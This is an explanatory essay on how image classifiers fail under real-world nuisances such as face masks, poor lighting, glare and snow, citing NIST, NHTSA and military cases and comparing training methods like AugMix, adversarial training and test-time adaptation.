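In early 2020, many travellers began wearing masks that hid the lower half of their faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests commercial face recognition, measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*).

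The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and gives the pair of templates a similarity score. It accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of error:

false non-match rate = the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold

false match rate = the share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold

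NIST tested face recognition algorithms on pairs of photographs, one from an application for an immigration benefit and the other from a webcam at a US border crossing. It used software to draw masks on the webcam photographs, so it could compare the same travellers with and without a mask. It set each algorithm's threshold to wrongly accept one impostor in 100,000 when nobody wore a mask.

The best algorithms rejected about 0.3% of genuine travellers without masks and about 5% of those wearing the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms with error rates below 1% on bare faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked travellers.

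For the median algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, a mask over the nose by 25, and a mask reaching almost to the eyes by 36. Most algorithms also made more errors with black masks than with light blue ones, and NIST does not know why.

### The same companies, tested again

NIST had told developers about the mask tests and invited them to submit new algorithms. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) gives the results NIST had by November 2020 for 65 of these. In this second comparison, a typical mask multiplied the false non-match rate by 27.7 for the median older algorithm and by 20.6, about a quarter less, for the median newer one.

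These medians include results from developers that had adapted their software and from others that had not. About 30 developers had both an older and a newer algorithm in the test, and all but three reduced their false non-match rate on faces with a typical mask. The table shows results for six developers on faces with wide, light blue masks that cover the nose.

| Developer | Bare faces, older | Bare faces, newer | Masked, older | Masked, newer |
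|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.11% | 0.48% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Fujitsu | 1.80% | 0.78% | 50.5% | 4.3% |
| Tevian | 0.61% | 0.38% | 50.4% | 5.5% |
| VisionLabs | 0.34% | 0.28% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Tech5 | 0.45% | 0.37% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Momentum Digital | 0.66% | 1.79% | 26.9% | 57.7% |

Idemia's error rate fell by a little more than half on bare faces but by a factor of 12 on masked ones, so general progress in face recognition can't explain the gain on masked faces. NIST didn't know which developers had adapted their algorithms for masks, but deliberate adaptation is the most likely reason for such a large gain in nine months. Tech5's newer algorithm, by contrast, was better than its old one on bare faces and slightly worse on masked ones.

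An algorithm that the company DeepGlint had submitted in November 2019, before the pandemic, still had the lowest error rate with a typical mask, 2.4%. The other companies were therefore catching up with it. Even DeepGlint's algorithm failed six times as often with masks as without them. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) estimates that masks set the technology back by two to three years.

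The improvement also depended on the colour of the mask. Tevian's newer algorithm rejected 5.5% of travellers in light blue masks, but 12.8% in black ones and 14.4% in red ones. Cyberlink's newer algorithm rejected 14% in light blue masks and 43% in red ones. A buyer who had tested either product only with light blue masks would have underestimated how often it rejected travellers in red ones.

Some of the gains came from better face detection rather than better comparison. The older algorithm from 3DiVi produced no template for about 60% of a sample of photographs with typical masks, which accounts for most of its 67.6% error rate. Its successor produced no template for only 1.3% and had an error rate of 29.0%. Idemia's older and newer algorithms each produced no template for only 0.7% of photographs, so nearly all of Idemia's gain came from better templates or better comparison.

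### Masks and impostors

A mask in the live photograph did not help impostors. When the photograph on file showed a bare face, masks usually reduced the false match rate slightly.

When both photographs showed masks, however, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. An algorithm that had wrongly accepted one impostor in 100,000 would then accept one in 10,000, or even one in 1,000. An airport could run this risk if it photographed passengers in masks at check-in and again at the gate, then compared the photographs. Ngan and colleagues found that only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept the false match rate roughly constant.

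These rates are averages over pairs of different people, and none of the impostors chose a covering to suit a particular target. The kind of intruder Fawzi and Frossard worried about might do so.

### Real masks and real cameras

NIST's digital masks had no patterns and fitted every face closely. They also couldn't affect the camera's exposure. Ngan and colleagues point out that a real dark mask may cause a camera to brighten the picture and overexpose the area around the eyes.

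The US Department of Homeland Security has tested face recognition on volunteers wearing actual masks. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes a 2020 trial in which 582 people went through a rough imitation of an airport check. The median system identified about 77% of masked people, and the best identified 96%. In 2021 the department tested 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms on 601 people. Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that the combinations identified, on average, 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them.

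The rise from 77% to 86% doesn't measure recovery, because the first figure is a median and the second an average, and the mix of products may have changed. In the 2021 trial, real masks almost tripled the failure rate, from 5% to 14%, whereas masks multiplied the median error rate in NIST's tests by 20 or more. The increase was proportionally smaller in the 2021 trial mainly because failures on bare faces were already much more common there, probably in part because they included failures to take a usable photograph. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the camera caused more errors than the algorithm did in the department's 2022 trial, which tested people in small groups.

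Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. According to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021), masks widened racial differences in accuracy even among the better systems.

### Poor lighting in Thai eye clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. According to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, Google Health developed a system that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Google's researchers then studied the system in 11 Thai clinics over eight months, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

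The nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Its developers had designed it to reject low-quality images instead of guessing. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even though the system was meant to give them a result within minutes.

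The laboratory accuracy and the rejection rate can both be correct. If a clinic submits 100 images, and the system rejects 21 and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result for about 71. The 90% covers only images that are good enough to grade, so a clinic manager also needs to know how many images the system rejects.

Hurried photography can also blur an image, so lighting may not have caused every rejection. It is also unclear how many of the rejected images a person could have read. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* suggests that an experienced clinician might know how to allow for such variation, and concludes that AI systems need training to do the same.

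Google and its partners later expanded their use of the system. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study at nine Thai primary care sites. The study excluded people if neither eye could be photographed, so its results leave out some of the hardest cases for a camera. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, and The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) describes a plan to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years. This growth suggests that clinics find the system useful, but it doesn't show that fewer images are rejected. Showing that would require comparing rejection rates at the same clinics before and after a change to the lighting or the software.

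### Glare, fog and dust on the road

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after identifying four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system, and the driver has to stay ready to take over. It relies on cameras, and a separate function called degradation detection is meant to warn the driver when the camera images are poor.

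NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies the failure of this function as the problem under investigation. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. By then it covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings that warnings came late or not at all and that the software lost track of vehicles ahead. In a later request for information, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation".

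Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how many miles the software drove in poor visibility. Nine crashes in a million miles would be one every 111,000 miles, while nine in a billion would be one every 111 million. A fair judgement would also require the crash rate of people driving without the software in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because the regulator suspects that some crashes went unreported, according to Jalopnik.

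The regulator is examining changes that Tesla has made to the degradation detection since the first crashes. An update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to the findings that Jalopnik quotes, so it could not have prevented the other six. The investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek. A driver may miss a silent yellow warning even if the software detects the glare in time.

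The engineering analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article also describes a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in California on October 13. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the software on. This crash should not be added to the nine because investigators had not confirmed that the software was active or that poor visibility contributed.

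Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software in November 2026. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. The 25-fold improvement is not specific to glare, fog or dust, so it doesn't show whether the problem under investigation has been fixed.

### A missile recogniser and a new viewpoint

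In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well in perfect conditions but badly after a "subtle tweak", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

*Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from the Argentine army's Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército, reprints part of an article about a trial of a target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the trial can't show how much harm the new angle alone did.

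Simpson said that the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", as quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021). The 90% was therefore the program's confidence, and the introduction to the Argentine reprint is wrong to describe the trial as measuring a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The program's accuracy with the first sensor is unknown.

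The gap between confidence and accuracy is still a serious fault. If an operator had checked only the answers with less than 80% confidence, they might have missed most of the program's errors. The Thai system, by contrast, withheld an answer when the picture was poor.

Simpson blamed the training data. The public account of the trial includes no later test with better data, so it contains no evidence that performance recovered.

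### Tanks in snow

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects in satellite images and other data. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank. People confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Figures for Maven's accuracy come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024, but the outlets that repeat them disagree on what they measure. According to Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Military Times applies the 84% and 60% to objects in general, and reports less than 30% for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are uncertain, so they support only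 the rough conclusion that bad weather made Maven much less accurate.

Soldiers' own score at spotting tanks in snow would show whether the snow hid the tanks from people too. The Kyiv Independent also reports that the technology was improving, but gives no second figure for snow.

### How field reports compare with laboratory tests

The NIST tests have a baseline on bare faces, a known number of photographs and results for both good and poor algorithms, though they leave out algorithms that have expired or that NIST has retired. The military and road cases each lack at least one of those three features. They also became public because something went wrong, and nobody publishes how many tanks or cars cameras recognise in bad weather. These cases can therefore show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens.

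The mask test results fit the laboratory finding that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Paravision's algorithm and 3DiVi's newer one both rejected 0.88% of genuine travellers with bare faces. With typical masks, Paravision's rejected 2.8% and 3DiVi's 29.0%. The differences between mask colours also fit the laboratory evidence that robustness to one form of a nuisance may not extend to another. The 2022 trial's finding about cameras is consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding, from photographs taken under controlled light, that a better camera setting could help as much as a larger model.

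Occlusion's effect on accuracy varies more. In the LAION-C test, stickers hid at least 66% of each object, and the best model named only 53% of the objects correctly. The largest NIST mask hid about 70% of the face, yet the best algorithms still accepted about 95% of genuine travellers. The tasks differ, since a border check only has to confirm one claimed identity. A mask also leaves the eyes and forehead visible, whereas stickers are scattered at random. The share of an object that is hidden is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless we also know which parts remain in view.

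Most laboratory tests also require the classifier to label every picture. They count a wrong label on a dark image as an error, but they don't measure how many patients a clinic has to send elsewhere or whether a driver gets a warning in time. An operator could make the whole system safer or more useful by changing the rejection threshold, the lamp or the warning sound, even if the classifier's accuracy under poor lighting stayed the same.

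Nearly all the figures from the field describe systems from 2024 or earlier. Recent web-scale models have made large gains on laboratory tests. Some products in use may already have those gains, but only repeated tests like NIST's on current products could measure that.

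## Experiments on improving robustness, and the case for more effort

Since 2016, researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust by altering the training images, redesigning the networks, simulating weather, training on the most harmful random changes, and letting networks adapt during use. Each approach has raised scores on some test. But classifiers in use will also meet conditions they weren't trained on, so the value of each approach depends on how well its gains carry over to those conditions.

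### Altered training pictures

Training on altered copies of pictures is called augmentation. A network that always sees the same alterations tends to memorise them, so Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed a method that produces varied ones. It treats each training picture as follows:

1. Make three altered copies, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
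2. Average the three copies with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original picture in a random proportion.

The blending keeps the object recognisable. The network then sees the original and two such mixtures, and training minimises this penalty:

penalty = error on the original + λ × disagreement among the three predictions

The disagreement measures how far each set of predicted probabilities is from the average of the three. It is zero if the network gives all three pictures the same probabilities, and λ sets its weight.

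AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline is worse than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same design, so such scores are best compared within one experiment. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, random operations alone cut the error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the disagreement penalty lowered it further to 11.2%.

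To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as blur, noise and contrast changes. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that this precaution isn't enough. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture creates an effect like motion blur, even without a blur operation. In their experiments, networks trained on these overlaid images did much better on motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

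They therefore built ImageNet-C̄ from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C. The table shows average error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
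| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on unfamiliar corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. Even AugMix helped unevenly, lowering the error rate by 25 points on one kind of noise but by only 0.3 points on a pattern of dark sparkles. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the unfamiliar corruptions, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses.

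*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with coloured geometric masks laid over photographs. After training on some masks, ResNet-50 networks generalised to new shapes and rotations but not to new colours. The results from Ibrahim and colleagues' rendered objects and from fine-tuning on LAION-C also suggest that training on a nuisance helps most with that nuisance.

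Later work has tried to widen the range of alterations. *PRIME* (2021) attributes its improvement over AugMix to more diverse basic operations, and also finds that mixing is crucial. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) suggests that mixing helps because it produces pictures close to the originals. AugMix produces many such pictures, whereas StyleAug, which changes a picture's style, produces none and brought no gain. But closeness may matter less if the network is also trained on the originals. In Mintun and colleagues' test, training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted photographs lowered its error on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points.

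*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruption. Some newer work, such as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), tests on both the familiar and the dissimilar corruptions, which makes it harder to mistake a narrow gain for a general one.

### Networks that smooth before subsampling

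A one-pixel shift can change a network's answer partly because many networks keep only every second position between layers. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) reduces this effect by smoothing the values before the network discards any.

Suppose one row inside the network contains the repeating values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, first takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then keeps every second value, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves by one position, max-pooling keeps the other values, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the next layer receives quite different input for the same object.

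Zhang's method first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with the value itself counting double. The two results are then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ by at most 0.25 instead of 1.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the strongest smoothing made the network give two shifted versions of a picture the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. Smoothing also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on its strength.

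These gains don't depend on training with shifted pictures. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifts gave two shifted versions of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. Training on shifted pictures raised this to 96.6%, and strong smoothing alone raised it to 98.1%. Using both raised it to 98.8%, though accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with shifted pictures alone.

Smoothing also helped with nuisances it wasn't meant for, cutting ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-C from 60.6% to 58.1%. The gain was smaller than AugMix's, but smoothing used no corruption-like training images.

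Other designs aim for exact invariance. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses the activation values to determine which positions the network keeps, so the choice moves with the object. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also changes the functions applied within each layer to handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The first design's guarantee covers circular shifts, in which whatever leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other. It doesn't fully apply when a real camera turns, because new scenery comes into view.

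Designers can also build networks that classify an image the same way when it is mirrored or rotated in the plane. But no simple rule converts an image of a truck's front into one of its back, or a clear scene into a foggy one. Redesigning the network therefore works well for a few nuisances that have an exact mathematical description, and helps much less with weather or viewpoint.

### Training on simulated weather

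A generator can learn to imitate a nuisance that nobody can write down a rule for. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas train a generator on unlabelled pictures from two conditions, such as clear weather and light snow. It learns to turn a clear picture into a snowy one, and a few adjustable numbers vary the result. Their main training method generates several snowy versions of each labelled picture and trains the classifier on the versions that cause the most error.

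They tested this on street signs with nuisances at levels 0 to 5. They trained the generator on levels 0 and 2, then tested the classifier on levels 3 to 5. The table gives accuracy at level 5. The two comparison methods had an advantage because they were also trained on labelled pictures from level 2.

| Nuisance | Ordinary training | Training against computed pixel changes | Training on simulated nuisances |
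|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

The gains therefore extend from mild to severe forms of the same nuisance, and also to new objects. A generator that had learned fog from ten ImageNet classes raised the accuracy of a classifier for 50 other classes from 8.7% to 24.6% in simulated fog. AugMix reached 29.1% in fog. Its scores for snow, contrast and brightness were about 1% or less, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes, so those figures probably reflect a faulty set-up.

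In all these tests, the classifier was trained and evaluated on the same kind of nuisance, so the results don't show whether training on snow helps with dust. The method is most useful to an operator who knows which condition to expect and can collect some unlabelled pictures of it.

### Training on the worst share of random changes

Adversarial training uses computed pixel changes to prepare a network for the worst change in an allowed set, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead allow errors on a small share of random changes. With a tolerance of 1%, the classifier must label an image correctly under at least 99% of these changes.

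Suppose training draws 20 random changes for one picture. Eighteen cause an error penalty of 0.1, one causes 1.0 and one causes 3.0. Ordinary training on random noise would minimise the average penalty, 0.29, while worst-case training would minimise the largest, 3.0. With a tolerance of 10%, the new method minimises the average of the two largest penalties, 2.0. In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value at risk and measures the average loss in the worst cases.

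Robey and colleagues also show mathematically why this can reduce accuracy less than worst-case robustness does. For two bell-shaped clusters of data in *d* dimensions, they prove that the extra error from requiring this kind of robustness shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The extra error from requiring worst-case robustness does not shrink to zero, however large *d* is. Results on CIFAR-10 with random noise of up to 8 of 255 colour steps follow the same pattern, although real photographs don't form two bell-shaped clusters.

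| Training | Unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD, a standard method) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training gives the best protection against random noise but almost none against an opponent who computes pixel changes to fool the classifier. An operator has to decide which threat matters before choosing a method.

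### PRBench and the choice of what to count

By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PRBench* that adversarial training usually gives the best robustness to random changes as well as to attacks. They compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes.

Their scores for random changes count only images that the network classified correctly before the change, so they ignore the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unchanged images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The "all images" columns show their scores multiplied by accuracy on unchanged images. These are slight underestimates, since noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Light noise changes each colour value by up to 3% of the full scale, and heavy noise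 by up to 12%.

| Training | Unaltered images | Light noise, initially correct images | Light noise, all images | Heavy noise, all images | Strongest attack | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Probabilistic | 89.9% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% | 30 |
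| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 99.6% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 44.8% | 27 |

Under light noise, adversarial training scores best on images that were classified correctly before the noise was added, but its standard version scores worst when all images are counted. Simple training on random noise scores best on all images and takes no longer than ordinary training. Under heavy noise, adversarial training is clearly best on both measures, so its benefit extends to stronger noise than the network was trained on.

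Zhang and colleagues object that Robey and colleagues included misclassified images, since being consistently wrong isn't robustness. But Robey and colleagues' definition counts an image that is always misclassified as a failure, so including it doesn't reward consistent errors. Excluding such images helps researchers separate robustness from accuracy, but for an operator, a truck misclassified in both clear and bad weather is still an error.

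The two studies' results also differ on whether simple noise training helps. Robey and colleagues found that it made no difference to the share of images that passed at a tolerance of 1%. The PRBench figures imply a rise from about 85% to 89% of all images. Differences in the networks or training settings may explain the discrepancy, so neither result should settle the choice of training method for a new system.

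These PRBench results concern pixel noise and computed pixel changes, so the hypothesis that adversarial training is enough shouldn't extend to weather or pose. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, adversarial training did not protect a digit network from rotations and shifts. Hardened versions of CLIP also did worse than the original on difficult natural photographs.

### Adaptation at test time

All these methods prepare a network before use. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network during use to the images it receives, without needing their labels.

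The simplest version uses batch normalisation, a feature of many networks that rescales the values inside the network by their average and spread in the training data. Fog lowers a picture's contrast, so the stored averages no longer fit, but the network can recalculate them from a batch of foggy pictures. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that this lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2%. Other methods give the network an extra task that needs no labels, or adjust its weights to make its predictions more confident.

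Adaptation has an advantage over augmentation because nobody has to foresee the nuisance. But good estimates of the new averages usually require several pictures taken in similar conditions. A camera facing a foggy harbour can supply these, while a system that receives single pictures from many sites may not. Adaptation also can't fill gaps in what the network has learned, such as what the underside of a truck looks like.

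Adaptation carries an added risk in the second kind of hostile environment, because an opponent who can submit many pictures could distort the averages on purpose. Making predictions more confident could also strengthen wrong answers. An operator who uses adaptation near opponents therefore has to protect the stream of pictures as well as the original training data.

### The argument for more effort

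Clean accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, so developers who pursue it alone can miss easy improvements. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's clean error by only 1.5 percentage points but its mean corruption error by 12.2. A buyer comparing only clean scores would have had little reason to prefer the AugMix version.

Failures also tend to cluster in conditions such as fog, which can make a harbour camera useless for days while barely affecting its average accuracy. Commercial incentives may not fix this, because a developer who removes every fog error gains almost nothing on a leaderboard whose test set contains almost no fog. The operator bears most of the harm from these failures and may not discover them until after buying the system.

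AI safety researchers have made related arguments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named robustness to distribution shift as one of five practical research problems. Their example is a cleaning robot whose habits are safe in an office but dangerous in a factory. They also worried that a system might be highly confident even when it is wrong in a new setting, which would hide the failure from its users.

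Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness as one of four main areas for research. Under robustness it included both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks, which correspond roughly to the two senses of a hostile environment.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) is a doctoral thesis supervised by Frossard, one of the group behind the 2016 claim. Modas, whose thesis work helped to develop PRIME, warns that real settings can be "noisy or even hostile". Modas argues that neither augmentation nor extra data is a definitive solution, and that a robust classifier should learn the concepts that define a class instead of cues that work only on particular test sets.

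### Whether larger models make the effort redundant

The opposing argument is that robustness has improved without much work aimed at particular nuisances. DINOv3 scores 19.6% on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 68.4% for ResNet-50 with AugMix. The evaluations differ in several details, but the difference in scores is far too large for those details to explain. On ObjectNet, models trained on web-scale data have closed most of a gap that once exceeded 40 points.

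Zimmerli and colleagues measured the trend across 36 models and six kinds of alteration, including masks, corruptions and changes of style. They recorded how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. This rate ranged from nearly 50% for ResNet-50 to 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model. When they considered model size and data together, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 12.5 percentage point drop in the rate, compared with only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in data.

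This argument is stronger because the benefits of targeted training carry over only partly to other nuisances. AugMix loses part of its benefit on unfamiliar corruptions, whereas a better general model may improve on many nuisances at once, including some that nobody has listed. If a team spends a year improving robustness to fog, the next general model could still handle fog better.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) offers a way to test whether safety research is redundant in this sense. It combines each language model's results on many ability tests into a single capability score, then checks how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlate with it. Many correlate closely. Progress on such a benchmark may therefore come from ordinary improvements in capability, even if a company presents it as progress on safety. Hendrycks, a co-author, also worked on ImageNet-C, AugMix and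 *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

The same test applies to image classifiers. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so research aimed only at that shift would look largely redundant. It was much worse at predicting accuracy under Gaussian noise or on tissue images from a new hospital, so work on those shifts could add something that general progress does not.

### Nuisances that improved less

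A problem can remain despite a close correlation, as the early ObjectNet results show. The possibility that a later model will close the gap is little help to a company that has to install a camera this year.

Improvement has also been uneven. The largest OpenCLIP model was as easy to fool with a badly chosen viewpoint as the smallest, and the gap between typical and unusual surroundings did not shrink from DINO to DINOv3. An average over several kinds of nuisance can hide such exceptions. Dünkel and colleagues note that larger models are more robust partly because they are more accurate to begin with, which isn't the same as losing less accuracy when a nuisance is present.

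Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, such as compression and brightness changes. They found the models "generally non-robust". The edits changed the models' internal descriptions of pictures and made applications that use those descriptions less accurate. Further training aimed at these edits improved robustness without making the models less useful. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that large pre-trained models do well on controlled datasets but often bring limited benefit on real-world ones, and that augmentation sometimes beats them.

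Engineers' choices about data and training account for some of the robustness that seems to come from scale. DINOv2 learns partly by matching its outputs for differently cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of a picture, so augmentation is part of how it became robust. Its developers also carefully selected its 142 million training images. In Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison, the largest DINOv2 model was slightly more robust than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

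Targeted training can also help when a large model is too slow or expensive. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for three extra passes on pictures with geometric masks. On a different arrangement of masks in the same colours, it came about as close to human accuracy as DINOv2-B, a model more than three times its size. The human comparison used only six people and 25 pictures at each of four strengths, but the improvement over the ordinary ResNet-50 was large. The training was narrow, however, and the retrained network had trouble with new colours.

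The evidence supports work on nuisances that general progress has done little to address, or that a particular operator already knows about, more than it supports another method that raises only the ImageNet-C average. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) still calls robustness a "significant and persistent challenge" and criticises researchers for testing defences against too narrow a range of attacks. Broader tests would help identify where extra work is worthwhile.

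The face-mask results suggest how much difference work on robustness can make. Idemia's newer algorithm rejected 5.4% of masked travellers. It would have rejected about 28% if its error rate on masked faces had fallen only in proportion to its error rate on bare faces.

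## What deployment in harsh and hostile settings requires

Operators need to know the consequences of a classifier's errors as well as how often they occur. If software at a staffed border check rejects a masked traveller, the traveller sees an officer and loses a few minutes. The same error at an unstaffed door in winter could leave someone locked out in the cold.

### From lower accuracy to a decision

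The case against deploying a fragile classifier has several steps:

1. The classifier makes more errors under some nuisance, such as fog.
2. That nuisance is common at the site, or an opponent can cause it or wait for it.
3. The errors do serious harm.
4. Nobody notices them in time to prevent the harm.
5. The available alternative, such as a guard, would do better in the same conditions.

Laboratory tests mostly deal with the error rate. The rest depends on the site, and an operator can estimate much of it with a multiplication:

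expected harm = frequency of the condition × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

Suppose 5% of vehicles arrive in fog, the classifier is wrong about 20% of those, a guard misses half of these errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. Errors in fog then cost $5 per vehicle, averaged over all vehicles. A more careful guard who missed only a tenth of the errors would lower this to $1, as would cutting the classifier's error rate in fog from 20% to 4%. This calculation is less useful for weapons, because people disagree about how to put a price on a wrongful death.

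When the object is rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 vehicles are army trucks, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of the army trucks and 99% of the other vehicles. It finds about 10 army trucks but also raises about 100 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. At 80% accuracy, it finds 8 and raises about 2,000 false alarms, so a soldier who fired at every alarm would fire at the wrong vehicle about 249 times in 250.

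### Half the errors in 5% of the images

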